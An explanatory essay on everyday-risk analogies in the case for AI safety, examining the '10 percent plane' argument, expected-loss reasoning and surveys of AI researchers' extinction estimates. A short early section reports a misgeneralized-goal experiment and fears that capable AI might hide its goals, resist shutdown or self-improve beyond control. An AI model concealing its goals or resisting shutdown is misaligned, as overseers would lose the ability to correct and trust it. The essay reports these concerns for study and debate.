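# Everyday prudence and insurance analogies in the case for AI safety

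## How everyday analogies are used to argue for action on AI risk

People who want more done about the dangers of artificial intelligence often reason from ordinary decisions about risk. Few people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Homeowners buy fire insurance that most of them will never claim on, and engineers make bridges stronger than the traffic requires. They argue that if these choices are sensible, so is caution about a technology that some of its developers think could kill everyone.

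The plane is probably the best known of these comparisons. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) gave it its usual form. The comparison reappeared in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The news site Axios remarked in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

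Everyday prudence does not always favour caution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. So the conclusion depends a good deal on which everyday situation the analogy starts from.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, lists three conditions that could together cause a loss of control: AI systems have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and the access and opportunity to do so. The tendency can arise without malice, because developers train AI systems rather than programming each behaviour, and training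 can produce a goal they did not intend. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system with a wrong goal would hide that goal or resist shutdown. Another worry is that AI will design its own successors faster than people can follow. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer writes that AI companies are starting to attempt such self-improvement. Other experts find these scenarios implausible, because they expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A review of test results, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found only weak support for such scenarios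 so far, but attributed this to immature testing methods and did not conclude that the risk is low.

### The form of the argument

Arguments by analogy have a standard template, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. One thing resembles another in certain known respects; the first has some further feature; therefore the second has that feature too, or one like it. Fitted to AI, the template becomes:

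1. In the familiar case, a prudent person takes precautions when the probability of disaster is *p*.
2. AI resembles the familiar case in the respects that matter.
3. So people should take precautions against an AI catastrophe, if its probability is about *p* or higher.

The premises of an argument by analogy can lend its conclusion some support but don't guarantee it, and counting resemblances is a poor way to judge how much support they give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an absurd example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, and swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. Nobody should infer that congruent line segments also gather in groups, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with flocking.

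The analogy therefore depends on whether AI shares the features that make the precaution sensible in the familiar case. For the plane, these are presumably that the passenger would die, the chance of this is high, staying on the ground avoids the danger, and the trip is not worth dying for. The second premise implicitly relies on a list like this, which people who use the analogy seldom write out.

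The argument can fail because its claim about the familiar case is false. An example is the claim that people everywhere insure themselves against unlikely disasters. Behavioural economists widely accept that individuals tend to underinsure against improbable, severe losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research that finds the same bias among managers of firms. The arguer can instead claim that prudent people would buy insurance, as the first premise above does. But the popularity of insurance is then no longer evidence for the premise, and the arguer has to explain why buying it is prudent.

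The value of *p* also needs checking, and correcting it may strengthen the case for caution. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a reliability engineer estimates that the highest annual risk well-run refineries routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.) That is about an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash, and a thousandth of the risk on the imaginary plane. Most familiar cases support precautions at probabilities far below 10 percent.

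A relevant difference between the everyday case and AI can also defeat the argument. Conitzer imagines two tenants in a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, and if the materials are flammable, one candle in either apartment will burn down the whole house. A person living there alone would leave the candles unlit, but a tenant whose neighbour is going to light candles anyway gains nothing by abstaining. AI has several competing developers, so a story with a single decision-maker leaves out this problem. Conitzer adds that his own story makes the dangers of self-improving AI sound better understood than they are.

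Differences between two cases can strengthen an argument from analogy as well as weaken it. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. He concedes that the engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, while AI experts were warning about systems that did not yet exist, which weakens the comparison. But the shuttle carried seven people and an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, which if anything gives more reason to listen to the warnings about AI. Differences can also be informative, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why.

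### The weak conclusion and the strong one

"Precautions" in the third step could mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban. The argument can have a weak conclusion, that the risk deserves some effort, or a strong one, that developers should stop or delay. People who draw the strong conclusion usually call for a pause, which would halt development of the most capable AI systems for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met.

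The one-sentence declaration in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) draws a weak conclusion, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could also sign it without contradiction because it does not require anyone to stop building AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) appeals to that declaration and also draws a weak conclusion, that ignoring the experts' warnings would be foolish given the potential harm.

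In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made a much stronger demand, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably". In the institute's polling, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes and rejects a version of the argument in which even a 1 in 10 chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. Harari and colleagues, who used the plane analogy to argue for slower deployment and for buying time, fall somewhere in between.

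The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among its textbook guidelines that the weaker the conclusion, the more plausible the analogy. It gives the example of Thomas Reid, who in 1785 listed ways in which other planets resemble Earth and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing later found the argument not implausible because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew too little about the properties that might bear on life. Analogies for AI invite both reactions, which are compatible because a comparison may be good enough to show that a danger merits study while leaving too much unknown to settle what to do about it.

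The plane analogy supports a pause only if boarding a plane and building AI are also alike in whether refusing removes the danger and in what is lost by refusing. A passenger who stays on the ground avoids the crash, but a country that halts its own AI projects may still be endangered by another country's. In response to the 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would delay innovation and give China an enormous advantage. Supporters of a pause can answer that it should be international, but defending that answer requires facts about treaties and rivals, which the plane analogy doesn't provide.

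Writers can slip without noticing between conclusions about how much risk is acceptable and conclusions about how much risk should be taken seriously. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. In the next sentence he infers that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. But a person can take a 1 in 1,000 risk seriously enough to investigate it and still accept it for the benefits that come with it. Most of Price's essay depends only on the lower threshold, the one for taking a risk seriously.

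### Probability, loss and cost

These analogies can also be read as deductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one of Aristotle's forms of argument from example can be recast this way. The example suggests a general rule, which is then applied to the new case. If a sound general rule explains why people should refuse the plane and insure the house, the analogy mostly illustrates that rule, and the dispute is then about what the rule implies for AI.

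The rule requires a probability, which may be a credence or an accident frequency. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. An accident frequency is a probability estimated by counting failures in many similar past cases, such as the 1 in 30 million risk of death per commercial flight in the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Nobody can count past AI catastrophes, so when Noetel (2026) compares expert assessments of AI with the safety of aviation in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, he is dividing credences by an accident frequency. That may be reasonable, but the result is not a measurement in the way that aviation's record is.

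Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size gives the expected loss. Suppose a house worth $400,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $400. A precaution is worth its cost when the reduction in probability, times the loss, exceeds the cost:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Here *p*₀ is the probability without the precaution, *p*₁ the probability with it, *L* the loss, and *C* the cost, including any benefit the person gives up. If better wiring halves the chance of fire, it saves $200 a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying at $150 a year but not at $300.

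The left side of the rule contains a *reduction* in probability. A 10 percent danger justifies no spending on measures that cannot lower it, while a tiny danger may justify spending on a cheap measure that removes it. Analogies that stress only how probable an AI catastrophe is therefore leave out how much the proposed action would lower that probability. This is easy to miss in the plane analogy because refusing to board takes the passenger's risk from 10 percent to zero.

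When the possible loss is death, economists commonly use the value of a statistical life, which takes the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death and scales it up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that amount, and the measure becomes unreliable for large risks. At that rate, a 10 percent chance of death is valued at $1 million, but many people would turn down $1 million to board a plane with that risk.

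The rule also leaves out risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Under the rule, a sure loss of $400 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $400,000 are equally bad, but most households would prefer the sure loss. Risk aversion raises what a person would pay to remove a danger entirely. Its effect on partial precautions is less clear, because the buyer may pay for the precaution and suffer the loss anyway.

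Applied to AI, this kind of reasoning can justify spending very large sums. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner acting for all of society, who would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even if its probability were 1 percent, which is at the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. That figure is for making the good outcome certain, so a research programme that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth less. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Charles Jones, who found it worthwhile to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk.

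The rule doesn't account for who chooses a risk and who bears it. Many people object more to a risk imposed on them without their agreement than to an equal risk they chose. The table compares four familiar cases on these points as well as on probability and cost, with AI in the last row. The precaution in each case is in brackets.

| Case | Source of probability | Consent | Decision-maker | Cost of precaution | Benefit forgone |
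|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane (not boarding) | Engineers' opinions in the story; accident frequency for real flights | Passengers can refuse | Each passenger | A lost fare or a later flight | The trip |
| Fire insurance (buying a policy) | Insurers' records of past fires | The household agrees to the contract | The household, sometimes its lender | The premium, a certain price for a promise of compensation | Whatever else the premium would buy |
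| Safety margins (building stronger than the expected load) | Material tests, measured loads, past failures | Users rely on building codes and seldom have a direct say | Engineers and regulators | Extra material and labour | Little: the bridge still opens |
| Risky surgery (declining or postponing it) | Results for similar patients, plus the surgeon's judgement | The patient agrees or refuses | The patient, with medical advice | The illness continues and may kill | Possible years of healthier life |
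| AI (safety research, or a pause) | Credences of researchers and forecasters | Most people have never agreed to the risk | A few companies and governments | Modest for research; large and disputed for a pause | Little for research; for a pause, delayed cures and other gains |

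## The plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing

### From a private talk to a common comparison

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, made the plane analogy famous in early 2023. Harris later told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people inside AI labs had called them that January. They turned the callers' worries into a talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which they gave to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco on March 9. In the transcript from The Singju Post, Harris says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. He compares this to half of a plane's engineers seeing a 10 percent chance "that everybody goes down", and adds that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane".

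The two men's *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed on March 24. Harari and colleagues ask readers to imagine being told by "half the engineers who built it" that a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing. "Would you still board?" they ask. They write that AI companies are "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane". The television anchor Lester Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin made the comparison to him in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*.

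The story changed as people retold it. By May, Manila Bulletin's column *The dark side of AI* (2023) attributed the warning to half of the AI researchers that Harris and Raskin "spoke to," although the figure came from a survey. In 2026, *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026) had an airline's chief executive tell passengers who had already boarded that nobody could estimate the odds of a crash, and Axios gave the warning to Boeing's head of safety. On November 30, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, gave it to a flight attendant and took the number from Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The 2026 versions omit the 2023 detail that half of the plane's makers share the worry.

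### What the argument assumes about AI

In its original form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The engineers who give the warning built the plane.
2. Half of them think it has at least a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard.
3. A sane person who heard this would not board.
4. AI is such a plane.
5. So sane people would not board AI.

The argument's only premise about AI is that it is like a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The other premises only produce a firm intuition about planes. They are about a plane, its engineers and a sensible passenger, and no discovery about AI could make them false.

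The statement "AI is such a plane" combines several claims. For the analogy to hold, AI researchers must understand AI roughly as engineers understand an aircraft they have built, and half of them must hold the view that the survey attributes to them. People must also still be able to decline at some point, as they can before boarding, and declining must be about as minor a loss as missing a flight. A reader can accept the survey and reject the other claims.

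Nobody should board the plane even if the other half of the engineers, whose views are not given, all think it perfectly safe. A passenger who trusts every engineer equally would still face an average estimate of 5 percent, or somewhat more if some of the worried half would go above 10.

A more awkward problem is that the analogy treats present and future AI as the same plane. The researchers were answering a question about future systems, while Harris and Raskin were objecting to the way companies were releasing the chatbots of 2023. Raskin even told the audience that AI improving itself until it escapes control was a real concern but "not what we're here to talk about". Harris and Raskin do connect the two by arguing that a powerful technology starts a race that no single player can stop. On that view, people who adopt today's chatbots are helping to bring about the later systems. But this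 is a claim about competition between companies, which the plane analogy leaves out.

The essay calls for slower deployment, and Harari and colleagues point out that drug companies have to pass safety checks before they can sell a medicine. In the plane analogy, this is like demanding an inspection and boarding if the plane passes, rather than refusing to fly.

### The price of a 10 percent risk

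Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measure the danger of flying in deaths per passenger boarding. Barnett prefers this measure because it is what someone about to board a plane would want to know. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, they found that the worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In the two safest of their three groups of countries, it was about one per 80 million.

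The latest estimate of deaths per boarding covers only US airlines. Berezovski (2026), in *Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation*, puts it at fewer than one death per 97 million boardings, as reported in AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective*.

The newest worldwide figures come from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which reports a "fatality risk" of 0.17 per million flights in 2025, or about 1 in 5.9 million, and a five-year average of 0.12, or about 1 in 8.3 million. IATA's measure weights every flight equally, however many people were on board. A crash that kills everyone on a small turboprop therefore counts as much as one that kills everyone on a large jet, which may partly explain why IATA's risk is higher than Barnett and Reig Torra's. IATA's figure also varies a lot from year to year. It was 0.06 in 2024,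 and two crashes accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths on board in 2025.

Multiplying each risk by a value of a statistical life of $10 million gives its cost to a passenger:

| Flight | Chance of death | Cost to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines, per boarding, about 2016–2025 | 1 in 97 million | $0.10 |
| Worldwide, per boarding, 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | $0.73 |
| Worldwide, per flight, 2021–2025 | 1 in 8.3 million | $1.20 |
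| Worldwide, per boarding, 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | $29 |
| The imaginary plane | 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 |

The US Department of Transportation now uses a higher value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, for analyses with a 2025 base year. That raises the cost of an average boarding in 2018–2022 to $1.04 and the cost of the imaginary flight to $1.42 million. The imaginary plane is about 1.4 million times as dangerous as the average real one, whichever value is used. A person would have to fly once a day for nearly 4,000 years to reach a 10 percent chance of dying in a crash.

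The million dollars is probably too low, since people tend to want more money per unit of risk as the risk grows.

The same arithmetic gives the highest risk worth taking for a particular trip. Suppose a trip is worth $1,000 to a passenger after paying for the ticket, and the alternative is to stay at home. Boarding makes sense if the chance of a crash is below $1,000 ÷ $10 million, or 1 in 10,000. The imaginary plane is a thousand times too dangerous. Even a passenger who thinks the engineers have exaggerated the risk a hundredfold has no reason to board, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash is an expected loss of $10,000. So the decision about an ordinary trip hardly depends on whether 10 percent is the right number.

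### Changing one feature at a time

Refusing to board is easy because the trip is worth little compared with a life, a safe plane will leave soon, and the passenger is in no danger on the ground. BrooklynDad_Defiant! adds the example of a bottle of water with a 10 percent chance of containing poison. Refusing it is easy for the same reasons, since the drink is worth almost nothing, other water is available, and the person is presumably not dying of thirst.

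To see how much each feature matters, let *p* be the chance that the plane crashes and *q* the chance of dying under the passenger's best alternative. Let *B* be what the passenger gains by taking this plane instead of that alternative, and *V* the value of a statistical life. Boarding is worth it when

*p* < *q* + *B* / *V*

Now suppose a safe plane leaves in an hour and the passenger would pay $30 to avoid the wait. Then *B* is $30, *q* is close to zero, and the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 330,000. That is close to the average risk passengers ran around 1970, when there were no safer airliners to wait for. The table shows variations on this case, with *V* kept at $10 million. The last two rows each change two features at once.

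| Situation | Highest crash risk worth taking | Verdict at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Trip worth $1,000; safe plane in an hour | About 1 in 330,000 | Refuse |
| Trip worth $2 million; safe plane in an hour | About 1 in 330,000 | Refuse |
| Trip worth $1,000; no other plane | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| 15 percent chance of dying on the ground; safe plane in an hour | Roughly the chance of dying during that hour | Refuse, unless two-thirds of the danger falls within the hour |
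| Trip worth $2 million; no other plane | About 20 percent | Board |
| 15 percent chance of dying on the ground; no other plane | About 15 percent | Board |

With one partial exception, no single change makes it reasonable to board the risky plane. A larger reward makes no difference while there is a safe plane, because the passenger can collect the reward an hour later. Removing the safe plane raises the acceptable risk about 33-fold, which is still far too little to justify boarding for an ordinary trip. Danger on the ground is a reason to take the safe plane, unless the danger will strike before that plane departs. Boarding the risky plane becomes reasonable when there is no safe plane and either the reward is very large or staying is more dangerous than flying. Bostrom's surgical patient is in the latter situation, with no safe alternative and an illness more dangerous than the surgery.

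Some people accept serious risks for a reward they cannot get more safely. Berezovski found that climbing Mount Everest is a million times as dangerous as boarding a US airliner, according to AviationPros' *How safe is air travel really*. That puts the risk of death at about 1 percent, a tenth of the risk on the imaginary plane. Many climbers go anyway, but most people never try.

A survey of 933 Australians comes closer to the choice about AI. Noetel reports that half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. (Catastrophe here includes biological and nuclear attacks that AI makes possible, so it is broader than extinction or permanent loss of control.) People who cared only about their own life expectancy should take that offer. For someone with 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of immediate death lowers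 life expectancy by about five months, and the reward is 20 years. Perhaps the people who refused were thinking of everyone else who would die, or didn't believe in the reward. Either way, people choosing for the whole world may refuse a large reward that a lone passenger would accept.

Harari and colleagues deny that the reward matters much. They grant that AI could help defeat cancer, but argue that the height of a skyscraper of benefits is irrelevant if its foundation collapses. The episode notes for Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) likewise argue that if the dystopia is bad enough, it doesn't matter how good the utopia is. Passengers who die in a crash do get nothing from the destination, but in the story the plane arrives nine times out of ten, and the passengers then benefit. If no reward could make up for a possible crash, nobody should take a real flight either,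 since real flights also carry some risk.

The safe plane is the part of the analogy that is hardest to match in AI. Its counterpart would have to be a safer way of getting the same benefits, most likely by building the technology later and more carefully. Australians seem willing to wait. In Noetel's survey, 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. At $10 million per statistical life, a cut of 4.5 percentage points is worth about $450,000 to each person, so a selfish person should accept the delay unless ten years of advanced AI are worth more than that. But the reduction in risk is a premise of the survey question. Airline passengers know that the next plane is safe because millions of similar flights have landed, whereas nobody has comparable evidence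 that AI built ten years later would be ten times safer. During the delay, people would also die of conditions that AI might have cured.

### Researchers are not certifying a finished machine

An aircraft engineer who gives a 10 percent chance of a crash is assessing a particular machine, using its fixed design, its test results and the long record of similar aircraft. AI researchers who give the same number are forecasting what will happen with systems that mostly don't exist yet. Unlike the engineer's estimate, their forecasts also have to account for what people will do in the meantime, including how much effort they will put into safety. One researcher could say 10 percent while expecting a great deal of safety work, and another could say it out of fear that there will be very little.

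Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than 100 years of safety data, whereas a researcher's probability of extinction is "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks averaging many such guesses doesn't help, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. Some of the people who give the numbers partly agree. Axios' *How AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The AI scientist Yann LeCun also thinks that any estimate is a wild guess, but he still considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

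The usual reply is that doubt among the people who make a technology is itself a warning, even without a reliable number. The chief executive in *The rhetoric of ruin* gives no probability, but the passengers have good reason to run for the door when he admits that nobody fully understands the science of flight and that any plane could fall out of the sky. Axios' version also accounts for the machine being unfinished. Its head of safety gives one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the *next generation* of aircraft and admits that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. This matches AI more closely, but it changes who has to decide. Passengers can't refuse to board an aircraft that nobody has built, so the question becomes whether Boeing should keep building it.

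The makers' motives partly determine how much their doubt counts as evidence. Companies normally want customers to think their products are safe, so an admission of danger carries more weight than a reassurance would. Shendruk suspects that AI companies have the opposite motive, because talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful and draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. This may explain some executives' statements, but it fits Jacob Coxon less well, since he resigned from Anthropic when he gave his warning.

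The makers' actions are also evidence. Engineers who sincerely gave a plane a 10 percent chance of crashing would ground it, but most of the worried researchers are still at work, even though they would die in the crash too. Perhaps they don't quite believe their own numbers. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, says that developers do believe their technology could cause extinction, but carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible developers. If he is right, the people whose warning the analogy relies on don't accept its assumption that staying on the ground is safe.

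Shendruk's objection that the 10 percent figure is a guess doesn't help the case for boarding on an ordinary trip. A passenger should refuse unless the risk of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000, and a guess of 10 percent is no reason to think it is that low. How good the guess is matters much more if there is no safe plane and staying on the ground is dangerous. Hinton's range is 10 to 20 percent. If the passenger has a 15 percent chance of dying on the ground, they should board if the true risk of a crash is 10 percent and stay if it is 20 percent.

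## What surveys of AI researchers found

### Where "half" comes from

The worried half of the engineers in the plane analogy stand for respondents to a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in summer 2022. AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (about 17 percent) replied. To keep the survey short, it gave most questions to only a random part of the sample.

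*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a survey with three questions about the worst outcomes. The oldest asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that it would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 25 percent put it at zero. Katja Grace, who led the survey, had come to think "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two questions about a more definite outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause this, and the median answer was 5 percent. The other asked how likely it was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10 percent.

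Harris spoke in San Francisco of extinction from our inability to control AI, which matches the control question almost word for word. The median answer to that question was 10 percent, so at least half of the people who answered gave 10 percent or more. He reported the question fairly, except that he left out disempowerment, which some respondents may have had in mind instead of extinction.

But only 162 participants answered it, so "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in an April 2023 blog post and traced it to the AI Impacts survey, which did not convince her. Sundin was blunter in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, and suggested that Harris and Harari should have had an AI check their facts.

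AI Impacts chose at random who got the control question, so although only 162 people answered it, the share giving at least 10 percent should be within about 8 percentage points of what it would have been if all 738 respondents had answered. The low response rate is a more serious reason for doubt, since 83 percent of the researchers contacted never replied.

### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two, and paid participants $50 each. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports results for the two questions from 2022, a new version of the extinction question that adds a time limit, and the older question about long-run effects.

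| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | About 660 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | About 660 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI that beats people at every task is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 51 percent must come from the question about control, because it was the only one with a median answer of 10 percent.

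Respondents gave higher odds to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one of the ways the second could happen. Grace noticed the same reversal in 2022 and thought it might have arisen because different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. That explanation looks weaker now that the reversal has recurred in a much larger sample, in the means as well as the medians. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture, and people give higher odds to what they can picture. If so, the plane analogy is based on the least trustworthy of the four medians.

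The question about long-run effects has the lowest mean in the table, which is also surprising, because two of its features should push the answers up. Participants had to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. They were also dividing 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have left less for the worst one. Whatever the reason, the average estimate roughly halves or doubles depending on the form of the question.

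A passenger who trusted all the engineers equally would use the mean of their estimates rather than the median. In the survey, the mean for each of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment is between 14 and 19 percent, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. This is well above the minimum mean of 5 percent implied by the plane story, so by this measure the survey is more alarming than the analogy.

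The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Other forecasts in the survey changed a great deal. In 2022, researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that AI would beat people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047. Researchers may think the danger doesn't depend much on when such AI arrives, or they may just write "5 percent" when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

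AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. At the end of October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described those results as "coming soon". Researchers writing about expert opinion in March 2026 still used the 2023 figures.

### The people who did not answer

The response rate was 15 percent, so the results could be very inaccurate if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies that most people could not have known what the survey was about. The invitation described its topic as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction came up only on the third page of questions. Of those who answered any questions, 95 percent reached the end, so few people can have quit because the later questions annoyed them.

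Her best evidence comes from a question about how much participants had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent said the subject was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their views on it.

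This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also means that many responses came from people with no considered view. Grace points out that those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers. More thought therefore doesn't seem to remove the worry, although people who worry about something also tend to think about it more.

Some sceptics may have deliberately chosen not to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they did not want to help the cause of slowing AI or draw attention to long-term risks. Grace thinks such people could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many, and argues that their absence would have little effect on the results.

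The published figures allow a rough check on non-response bias. On the question about long-run effects, 57.8 percent of participants gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose some non-respondents were sceptics who would have answered close to zero, and the rest would have answered like the participants. The sceptics would have to make up about 16 percent of non-respondents to bring the median below 5 percent. On the question about control, 51 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance, and that majority would become a minority if sceptics made up just 2 or 3 percent of non-respondents. The claim that half of researchers give at least 5 percent is therefore fairly robust, but the claim about 10 percent could easily be wrong.

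Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that busy senior people are less likely to respond. She is right, as researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But their views were much the same as those of other respondents, with 59 percent giving at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure was 48 percent for people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

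She also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might well be less worried about extinction and more worried about discrimination or privacy. Even careful attention to response rates cannot correct for people who were never invited.

### The questions themselves

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained to Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required participants to assume that AI will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. That is a fair criticism of the question about long-run effects, but not of the extinction and control questions, which didn't require that assumption. A researcher who thinks such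 AI is impossible could answer zero to those.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The control question gives at least a rough mechanism and drew higher estimates, so vagueness probably didn't inflate the others. Still, if naming a mechanism can raise the median from 5 to 10 percent, the answers depend heavily on wording.

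Critics say the survey asked leading questions. Grace responds in part that half of the participants were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Critics also point to funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on extinction risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder.

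People may also write "5 percent" when they mean something far smaller. Grace cites a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001 percent would round to 0 or 1, not to 5, and that many respondents gave 10 or 50 percent, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny number. That seems right for most of the answers, but such a large gap suggests that some people have no settled probability in mind until they are asked.

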